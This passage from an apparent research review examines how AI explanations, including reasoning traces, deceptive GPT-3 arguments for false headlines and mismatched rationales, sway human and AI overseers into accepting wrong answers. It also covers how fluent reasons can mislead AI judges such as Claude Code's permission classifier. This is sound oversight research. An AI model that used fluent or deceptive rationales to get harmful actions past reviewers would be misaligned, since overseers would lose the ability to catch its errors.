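The result matches the cost account. In the large mazes, the estimated effect of the written directions was less than a tenth of the effect of the drawn route. However, the comparison between written directions and no explanation was exploratory, and the experiment was unlikely to show the effect the cue account predicts, because the researchers deliberately avoided anything known to raise trust and participants saw the AI make mistakes during training. A long list of lefts and rights also sounds less expert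 than a fluent paragraph.

Two further studies support the idea that people accept wrong advice when checking it isn't worth the effort. In one, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In the other, which had 114 participants, people relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

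Rewarding people for accuracy only partly solves the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI. These experiments tested advice in general, not explanations.

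Kim and colleagues' experiment also fits the idea that people accept wrong advice less often when it is easy to check. Sources gave people a quick way to check, and cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation. These sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike the invented links that raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but opened none. People chose whether to open them, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one.

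Some explanations in the same experiment contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so part of the difference may come from the questions they accompanied.

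Explanations don't always increase overreliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analyses to an AI's predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or overreliance. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which explanations raised acceptance of right advice but not of wrong advice. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations added no further benefit on average. Because that result is an average, explanations may still help in some tasks and do harm in others.

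Wrong advice was unusually easy to check in the mazes because a wrong route always crossed a wall that people could see. A written argument for a wrong answer can omit the fact that would expose the error, and checking the argument may take as much work as answering the question from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading test, where working through the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

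## Language-model explanations of wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as a right one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people judge a model's answers when given different kinds of explanation.

The 125 participants had finished high school, so they knew some maths, physics and chemistry. But the problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups:

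- Answer only: the problem and R1's answer.
- Reasoning trace: the answer and the full intermediate text that R1 wrote before giving it.
- Summary: the answer and a summary of the trace, by another model, in under 250 words. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show their users something like a summary instead of the full trace.
- Argument for: the answer and up to 250 words on why it is correct. The model DeepSeek V3 wrote these from the problem and the answer alone.
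- Two-sided explanation: the answer and V3's arguments both for and against it, with up to 250 words for each side.

After each judgment, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points | Wrong share of accepted answers | Explanation rated helpful |
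|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

### Did only the two-sided explanations help?

In a study by Palod and colleagues, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided explanations did. Discrimination was 21.0 points with traces and 20.8 with two-sided explanations, compared with 6.2 for the answer alone. People who saw traces also accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improved discrimination.

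The researchers base their conclusion on another comparison, with showing the answer alone. They write that only two-sided explanations led people to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But the summaries also did both, though they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by less.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations. The percentages work out to 45 of 96 wrong answers accepted, compared with 52 of 96 for the answer alone. Chance alone might produce a drop of about this size (7.3 points), because a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points when each group makes about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even the largest gap in the column, 11.1 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, is not significant (p is about 0.12).

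The gains in discrimination are uncertain too. Discrimination was about 15 points higher with either traces or two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, but a rough 95% confidence interval for each gain runs from −5 to +34. Traces and two-sided explanations may not be equally good, because the difference between them could be almost 20 points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these calculations treat every judgment as independent, although each person made eight judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

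The clearest change in the table is that acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points with traces and 13.6 with one-sided arguments. A simple test gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. Palod and colleagues reported no significance tests for these comparisons, and a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence when there are so many comparisons.

If the percentages are roughly right, whether traces or two-sided explanations are better depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful its mistakes are. Traces led people to accept more right answers, and two-sided explanations led them to accept fewer wrong ones. These advantages cancelled out in the experiment because half of the answers were wrong. If 90% had been right and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. Someone who approves medical doses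 might still prefer two-sided explanations, because accepting a wrong dose is much worse than rechecking a right one.

### Why arguments against an answer might help

A two-sided explanation could help by pointing to the actual mistake, or it could work as a general warning that makes people more reluctant to accept any answer. One of the published examples looks more like a warning. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was that the symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that someone might forget to halve the result. A person could make these mistakes with such an integral, but R1 had not. Such objections are a kind of placebo criticism, since they contain no information about whether the answer is wrong.

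Compared with the one-sided argument, the two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points and of wrong answers by 11.1. If it had only made people more cautious in general, the two drops should have been similar. The larger drop for wrong answers would fit a mix of general warning and useful criticism, but the difference between the drops could easily be due to chance. A group that saw the same vague objections with every answer would have helped to separate the two effects.

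Traces may have helped for a similar reason. R1's trace for the integral includes the line "But wait: Is that property always valid?", after which R1 derived the rule again. A trace can therefore show which steps the model rechecked, while a summary or a one-sided argument leaves most of this out. This is a guess, because the study did not analyse which parts of the traces people used.

The explanations also seem to have affected people differently depending on what they already knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often their judgments were correct.

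| Could the person solve the problem? | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Argument for | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Perhaps, with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| No | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who could not readily solve the problem did no better than chance when they saw only the answer, which makes sense because a bare "A" or "B" gives them nothing to judge. People who said they knew the solution did best without an explanation and were right less often with a trace or a two-sided explanation. Reading a page of doubts and objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. But few of the judgments fall into this category, so the drop may be due to chance.

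### A "false trust" rate that falls as people accept more

Palod and colleagues' main measure is a "false trust" rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The false trust rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it measures reliance rather than people's ratings of their trust. It also differs from overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. When half of the answers are wrong, someone who accepts everything has a false trust rate of 50%, and someone who decides by tossing a coin has the same rate on average.

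The group that saw only the answer had the worst rate, 47.3%, because its members could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the 110 answers they accepted, 52 were wrong. Palod and colleagues say these people knew too little about the subjects to judge an answer on its own.

An explanation can lower the false trust rate by making people accept more right answers, even if it doesn't help them reject wrong ones. People who read one-sided arguments accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw only the answer (58.0% compared with 54.2%), yet their false trust rate was lower, at 43.9%. All four kinds of explanation lowered the rate, so Palod and colleagues are wrong to say in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation.

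The one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did, while the traces raised it only for right answers. If people had taken the traces merely as a sign of competence, they should have accepted more wrong answers too. However, an experiment of this size could easily have missed a rise of several points.

### The explanation that people found least helpful

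People rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, and the reasoning traces least helpful. But a different model wrote the arguments without access to R1's reasoning, so they could not have been based on how R1 reached its answer. The trace was at least part of the process that produced the answer, whether or not it described that process faithfully. As with the placebo texts in the nutrition app, feeling that one has understood is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

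The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how people judged answers when they did and did not find the explanation helpful.

| Explanation and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 89% (55 of 62) | 84% (43 of 51) | 4 |
| Trace, not helpful | 53% (20 of 38) | 22% (11 of 49) | 30 |
| Two-sided, helpful | 73% (53 of 73) | 45% (30 of 66) | 27 |
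| Two-sided, not helpful | 52% (12 of 23) | 50% (15 of 30) | 2 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, and they told right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. The pattern was reversed for two-sided explanations. This is better evidence for two-sided explanations than the overall figures, because it suggests that people who feel helped by them do judge better.

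However, people rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, so the decision may have influenced the rating rather than the reverse. Someone who had just rejected an answer may have been unwilling to call its reasoning helpful. That could explain why people so often accepted the answers whose traces they rated helpful, but it doesn't obviously explain why the two kinds of explanation showed opposite patterns.

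### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study had to judge technical answers that they could barely follow. News headlines are easier to understand, and most people have some idea which ones sound plausible. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is the final report of the experiment in which GPT-3 invented a bus tour to support a false headline. In it, 589 people made 11,780 judgments of headlines, and a separate group of 610 people made 12,200 judgments of trivia statements.

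Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw GPT-3's explanation. The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong verdict and honest if it supports a right one. They selected the most relevant of several explanations for each statement, so the results apply to fairly good deceptive explanations. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

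| Statement and verdict | Belief with verdict only | Belief with explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, called false | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False headline, called true | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True headline, called true | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True headline, called false | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |
| False trivia, called false | 2.29 | 2.27 | −0.02 |
| False trivia, called true | 3.48 | 3.47 | −0.01 |
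| True trivia, called true | 3.81 | 3.90 | +0.09 |
| True trivia, called false | 2.43 | 2.25 | −0.18 |

For headlines, a deceptive explanation moved belief a quarter of a point further than a wrong verdict alone. The wrong verdict had a much larger effect, shifting belief by 0.71 points for false headlines and 1.01 for true ones. The study's text gives larger numbers for true headlines, −1.72 for the wrong verdict and −0.72 for the explanation, but these are interaction terms. They measure how much each effect differs between true and false headlines, not the change in belief for true ones.

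Adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict shifted belief by only a quarter of a point, but that was enough to reverse people's average judgment. With the wrong verdict alone, they believed true headlines slightly more than false ones (2.61 compared with 2.39). With the explanation added, they believed the false headlines more (2.64 compared with 2.36).

For trivia, the explanations made no significant difference, but wrong verdicts alone moved belief by more than a point. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about trivia because they have less at stake. People who don't know whether an aeroplane's black box is black may instead take the AI's word for it, with or without an explanation.

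The people who trusted AI most were the most influenced by wrong verdicts. But the additional effect of an explanation did not depend significantly on trust. Sceptical people may therefore be just as open to a deceptive argument, as Sergeeva and colleagues also suggested. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more swayed by deceptive explanations (p = 0.02), though the study did not test their actual knowledge.

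### Were the deceptive explanations more convincing than the honest ones?

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People changed their ratings of headlines by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one (p = 0.003).

This comparison favours the deceptive explanations. If someone already believes that a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation can raise their rating only a little, while a deceptive one can lower it much further. The figures also include the effect of the verdict itself, so they show that wrong advice changed people's minds more than right advice did, but not that the deceptive arguments were better.

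The team's earlier pilot, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing As Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), reached a different conclusion, as its title states. In it, 128 people made 1,792 judgments of 14 headlines, all with explanations from GPT-3. Honest explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 24 percentage points, and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount.

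Although the averages are equal, the results for true and false headlines differ greatly. To make this easier to see, the table converts the accuracy scores into belief, from 0% (everyone rated a headline definitely false) to 100% (everyone rated it definitely true).

| Belief in the headline | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 53% | 37% |
| After an explanation of why it is true | 84% (honest) | 74% (deceptive) |
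| After an explanation of why it is false | 42% (deceptive) | 21% (honest) |

Explanations that a headline was true raised belief in it by 31 to 37 points, and explanations that it was false lowered belief by 11 to 17 points. The side an explanation argued for mattered most, and its honesty made little difference. People kept some judgment, though, and still believed the true headlines more than the false ones after either kind of argument.

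The pilot is weaker evidence for "just as convincing" than these averages suggest. The researchers didn't test for equivalence. They inferred that people believe deceptive explanations as readily as honest ones from the finding that deceptive ones significantly lowered accuracy. The pilot also had no group that saw only the verdict, and the larger study suggests that much of the change would have happened without any explanation. Half of the pilot's participants thought the explanations came from a human fact-checker, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or trust.

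### Does the reason have to support the verdict?

Danry and colleagues tested whether people respond only to the presence of a reason or also to whether it supports the verdict. They classified each explanation as logically valid, meaning that the verdict must be true if the explanation is, or invalid. For a false report that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, GPT-3 gave a quotation about whether to vote for Hillary Clinton, which is invalid because it has nothing to do with divorce.

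An explanation can be valid without being informative. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the deceptive explanation was that Biden had never visited troops in Poland. This explanation is valid because the headline would be false if it were true, but it does little more than repeat the verdict. Validity in this study therefore partly measures whether an explanation stays on the subject.

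People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (average belief 2.35) than when it was valid (2.58), and the interaction was significant (p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or trivia.

This is only weak evidence that people noticed the faulty logic. Each headline had a single deceptive explanation, so the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe. The analysis also seems to have included people who saw no explanation, because both averages are lower than the 2.64 for everyone who saw a deceptive explanation of a false headline. That would be impossible if the analysis covered only those people.

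In the 2024 version of the study, the researchers had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to think that each explanation supported its verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher scores changed belief more, both for false headlines (p < 0.001) and for true ones (p < 0.01). How true the explanations seemed had no significant effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the scores are a model's estimates of what readers would think. Still, the result is consistent with the findings on health statements, where an irrelevant text about soda did not seem to make people believe the AI more.

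### Plausible reasons for random predictions

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, used a system that could justify any prediction, much as a language model can, though it was not one. It predicted whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. All the predictions were random, and the researchers chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

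A simple algorithm then searched real data for similar cases that agreed with the prediction. For one person, it reported that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk of a stroke. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases agreed, it instead listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction. The facts were real but had no influence on the prediction, so these explanations were in effect sham attributions.

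Each of the 162 participants made eight predictions and could change each one after seeing the system's prediction. When the two differed, people who saw explanations had 2.18 times the odds of switching to the system's answer (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). Among people with no confidence in their first answer, an estimated 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without one. Explanations also made people more confident in their final predictions and more likely to agree with the statement "I trust the system" (odds ratio 2.68, p = 0.005).

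In the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, a sham explanation raised both trust and reliance. In the song-contest experiment by Spillner and colleagues, random reasons raised stated trust, but slightly fewer people switched. Sadeghi and colleagues had about twice as many participants, so their result deserves more weight, although the interval for switching only just excludes no effect. They did not report results for right and wrong predictions separately. Since the predictions were random, following them more often would not be expected to make people more accurate.

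### False reasons seen alone and side by side

People may be better at noticing a bad explanation when they have another one to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters using AI assistants to choose headlines, and saw suggestions with 11 styles of explanation. In some styles, the model gave its reasons before or after the headline. In others, the researchers had told it to give a deliberately false reason. In one style, which is close to a placebo explanation, the model gave no reason and only claimed to have thought carefully about its answer.

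When people rated each response separately, its style made no significant difference to whether they agreed with "I trust this assistant" (p = 0.60). The average rating was close to 4 out of 5 for every style, including the false reasons. When the same people ranked responses side by side, they put false reasons below the model's ordinary ones, and the empty claim of careful thought below both. Several participants said this claim made a response less trustworthy.

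The separate ratings do not prove that people trusted all the styles equally, because the study had no equivalence test and high ratings leave little room for differences. Rankings, however, force people to choose even when they have only a slight preference. The model's ordinary reasons may also have been unfaithful, so the study compared reasons the model invented on instruction with reasons it gave without being told to lie.

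Even so, the contrast matters in practice because people usually see one answer at a time. They may prefer real explanations when asked to compare them in an experiment, yet trust a false one in everyday use. The study also cannot show whether comparing explanations would help anyone catch a mistake, because a preference for headlines has no right answer.

### Longer explanations

People can also find an explanation more credible because it is long. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Most of the questions required specialist knowledge, so participants had to judge by the model's explanation. When they saw the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right.

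In a second experiment, the researchers used explanations of three lengths, with three levels of certainty in the opening words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more likely to be correct, which is a kind of presence effect within real explanations.

The certainty of the wording also affected people. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. When the certainty of the opening words matched this probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that opens with uncertain wording can therefore inform people, if the model gave its answer a low probability.

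Longer explanations aren't always more persuasive. In the 2024 version of the headline study, longer deceptive explanations were less effective at making people doubt true headlines (p = 0.004), and length made no significant difference for false ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 64.5% of all answers when shown the full trace, 58.5% when shown its summary, and 66.0% when shown a one-sided argument of at most 250 words. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. If they are real, a short text that argues confidently for an answer may persuade people as well as a long one that shows the model's doubts.

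## Mismatched explanations shown to AI judges

Language models now read many explanations before any person does. Researchers call a model that grades or approves another model's output an AI judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask users for permission before running a risky command. Since August 2026, a second model has made these decisions by default on most subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the model stopped 89% of the same commands. If a good-sounding reason can persuade such a judge, a harmful action may go ahead before anyone sees it.

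Researchers also use models in place of people in experiments, mostly because models are cheaper. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost of checking whether a rationale is well grounded at about $0.60 with three human annotators and $0.017 with the model GPT-6 Astra. People accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that the model accepted. This agreement makes the model useful for screening, but it doesn't show that models and people react to explanations in the same way.

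### Shuffling the explanations

Lukassen and colleagues used AI judges as substitutes for readers without technical training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an explanation for 60 forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

In the placebo experiment, the judges guessed how far off each forecast was (under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or 30% and over) and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecast, the model's inputs, the SHAP values and the model's typical error. In some cases they also saw the real explanation, and in others an explanation of a different week.

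The researchers made these mismatched explanations by shuffling the real ones, so the two conditions contained the same texts and differed only in whether each text appeared with the forecast it explained.

| Result | No explanation | Real | Mismatched | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% | +0.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Confidence, both judges | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
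| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the experiment was a poor test of whether the explanations' content helped. The error was between 5% and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a judge that always gave that answer would have scored 48.3%, slightly more than the judges scored with real explanations. The explanations also mostly restated numbers the judges already had. Lukassen and colleagues estimated a 43% probability that real and mismatched explanations led to practically equivalent accuracy, far below the 95% they required.

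### Did the presence of text raise confidence?

Lukassen and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the presence of text raised the judges' confidence and that its content did not matter. Judges were clearly more confident with real explanations than with none (p = 0.002), while the increase with mismatched explanations just missed significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between real and mismatched explanations (p = 0.12), but the researchers ran no equivalence test for confidence. On average, mismatched text raised confidence about two-thirds as much as real text did, so the content may well have contributed the rest.

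Most of the increase in DeepSeek-R1's confidence depended on having the right explanation, whereas GPT-4o was no more confident with real explanations than with none, and slightly more confident with mismatched ones. The judges gave the top confidence rating to 15 guesses made with mismatched explanations, and only 2 of those guesses were right. At least 11 of the 15 ratings came from GPT-4o.

Another of the five experiments compared real explanations with none on the same forecasts. Confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 with explanations, but this time the increase was not significant (p = 0.62). So even the clearest result from the placebo experiment is less certain than its p-value suggests.

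A shuffled explanation also still contained some relevant information. The researchers had asked the writers to say how much confidence readers could place in each forecast. For one week, GPT-4o cited the forecasting model's typical error and wrote, "You can reasonably trust the prediction," although that forecast was 15.7% too low. The typical error is the same for every week, so this reassurance would fit any other forecast equally well. The mismatched texts may have raised the judges' confidence because they contained such reassurances. A text of the same length that gave no opinion on the forecast would have been a better test of whether the mere presence of an explanation raises confidence.

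In another experiment, the judges predicted how a forecast would respond to changed inputs. In a further one, they learned from five worked examples before judging a new forecast. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either. When the new forecast had no explanation, confidence in judging it was 3.57 whether or not the worked examples had explanations. This fits the idea that a text raises a judge's confidence only while the judge can see it, though the researchers did not test that directly.

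### A fluent account of distorted inputs

Explanations did more harm when the forecasts were based on bad data. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's recent electricity use with values far outside the normal range for the season. In the cold months, for example, they set the previous week's use to about 51 kWh, less than a third of the household's average. They then produced new forecasts, SHAP values and explanations from these inputs. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable and were told to check whether the inputs suited the time of year.

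| Forecasts that the judges called reliable | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Distorted inputs | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Discrimination, in points | 25.0 | 13.3 |

Showing AI judges an explanation cut the share of unreliable forecasts they detected from 30% to 15%. Most of this drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o detected only 5% without an explanation and about 1% with one.

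The explanations probably reassured the judges by presenting a suspicious number as a reason for the forecast. A judge that sees 51 kWh for a week in January might suspect a broken meter. An explanation that low use in recent weeks pulled the forecast down can make the number look like an ordinary input. This explanation is faithful, because the low number did pull the forecast down, but it omits that the number is implausible. The models that wrote the explanations had the same inputs and the week of the year, so they could have pointed this out, but they only described the calculation.

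This experiment had no mismatched explanations, so it can't show whether the judges responded to the account of the bad inputs or to any fluent text. The researchers could have tested this by giving the judges the distorted forecasts with explanations from normal weeks. If detection had still fallen to 15%, the account of the bad inputs would not have been necessary for the drop.

### Newer judges and more obvious mismatches

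Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested empty and mismatched explanations separately in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 AI judges (including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The ordinary explanations supported the proposed answer whether or not it was right, and the mismatched ones came from other questions of the same general kind.

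| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 |
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 |
| Empty | 74.9% | 54.5% | 20.4 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 |

These results suggest that AI judges respond to what an explanation says, not just to its presence. Ordinary explanations made the judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. Empty ones made them slightly less accepting, which did not happen with the people who used the nutrition app. Mismatched explanations led the judges to reject most answers, including most of the right ones.

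Cai and colleagues separated the judges' willingness to accept answers from their ability to tell right from wrong, using two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the judge discriminates better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Ordinary explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average but did not clearly change d′ (+0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to +0.26). Empty explanations raised c by 0.08 and mismatched ones by 0.95.

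The mismatches were much easier to notice here than in the energy study. One example paired a question about which country had the second-lowest GDP per person with a passage about Tajikistan's disease burden. In the energy study, a shuffled explanation still described the same house, kinds of inputs and model, with only some of the numbers wrong. AI judges may therefore, like people, penalise reasons that look wrong but overlook subtler faults. The two studies also measured different things, since a judge can become more confident in its own guess without becoming more willing to accept someone else's answer.

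The empty text was also an imperfect placebo. It ended with the statement that a conclusion could be drawn "with moderate confidence", which may have made the judges more cautious. Human annotators also found it less readable than the ordinary explanations.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Among the eight open models, ordinary explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations, although Luna accepted more on a separate set of images. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may not hold for judges that spend longer on each case.

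### Judging with the reasoning removed

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed AI judges an answer either alone or with its reasoning trace. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The acceptance rates below come from the study's published shares.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with trace | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with trace |
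|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

The traces made Qwen3-8B accept most of its own mistakes, but they made the stronger DeepSeek and Claude models stricter. Tu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but most of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers, right and wrong alike, would have raised accuracy anyway. Claude's discrimination fell from 62 to 48 points. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 52, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

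Strictness also depended on the source and content of the reasoning, not just its presence. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant facts into a trace, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false facts strengthened this effect.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's account of why an action is safe. When Anthropic's engineers included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the judge did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic gives no figure for the drop. The engineers added both kinds of text at once, so the agent's reasons may not have caused the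 drop.

### How far the results apply to people

The energy study had no human participants and used data from one household. Its judges were also old by late 2026, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that people may be even more susceptible to fluent explanations, but their experiments can't test this.

Newer models still differ from people in how they judge reasons. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked nine models and 195 people to grade solutions to maths problems. Some solutions had the right final answer but reasoning that was circular, out of order, or missing a step or premise. People correctly withheld full marks from these solutions 74.5% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 51.6% for GPT-5. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the models' set also included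 harder problems.

Models often worked out the answer themselves, found that it matched the one given, and then overlooked or excused the faulty reasoning. They caught most of the circular solutions, which are the closest to placebo explanations. But GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one that justified its answer with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and wrongly attributed an equation to it. The solution did include a claim that its answer met the problem's conditions, so it was not completely empty.

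What an AI judge notices also depends on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated faithful from unfaithful explanations, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When asked whether changing the facts named in an explanation would reverse the decision, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.97 at distinguishing the explanations where it would from those where it wouldn't.

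Models can also give different reasons from the people they replace. In *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model took the place of judges and law students in a legal experiment. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never mentioned policy, while 63% of the students did.

The confidence result in particular may not carry over to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people in which explanations made no significant difference to their confidence in their decisions (p = 0.65). But Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident when an AI's answer was wrong. Neither experiment used mismatched explanations, and only a test that gives them to people can show whether people's confidence depends on having the right explanation.

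## What the results mean for oversight that relies on a model's reasons

The people and AI judges in these experiments did a small version of a job that is becoming common. A language model proposes something and gives its reasons, and an overseer decides whether to let it through. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a task, such as a bug to fix or a question to answer.
2. It proposes an action or an answer.
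3. It states its reasons in a short rationale, a full reasoning trace or both.
4. The overseer approves or rejects the proposal.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a database. The agent looks through the code, proposes to delete a table of old orders, and adds, "No part of the application uses this table any more." If the developer approves the plan, the agent deletes the table.

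Companies also use this procedure to train models. A human rater grades a model's answer and explanation. Another model learns to predict such grades, and training then adjusts the first model to earn higher grades. Approving a bad answer therefore has a wider effect than a developer's approval of a single bad plan, because it also teaches the model to write similar answers.

### Can a model's reasons be placebos?

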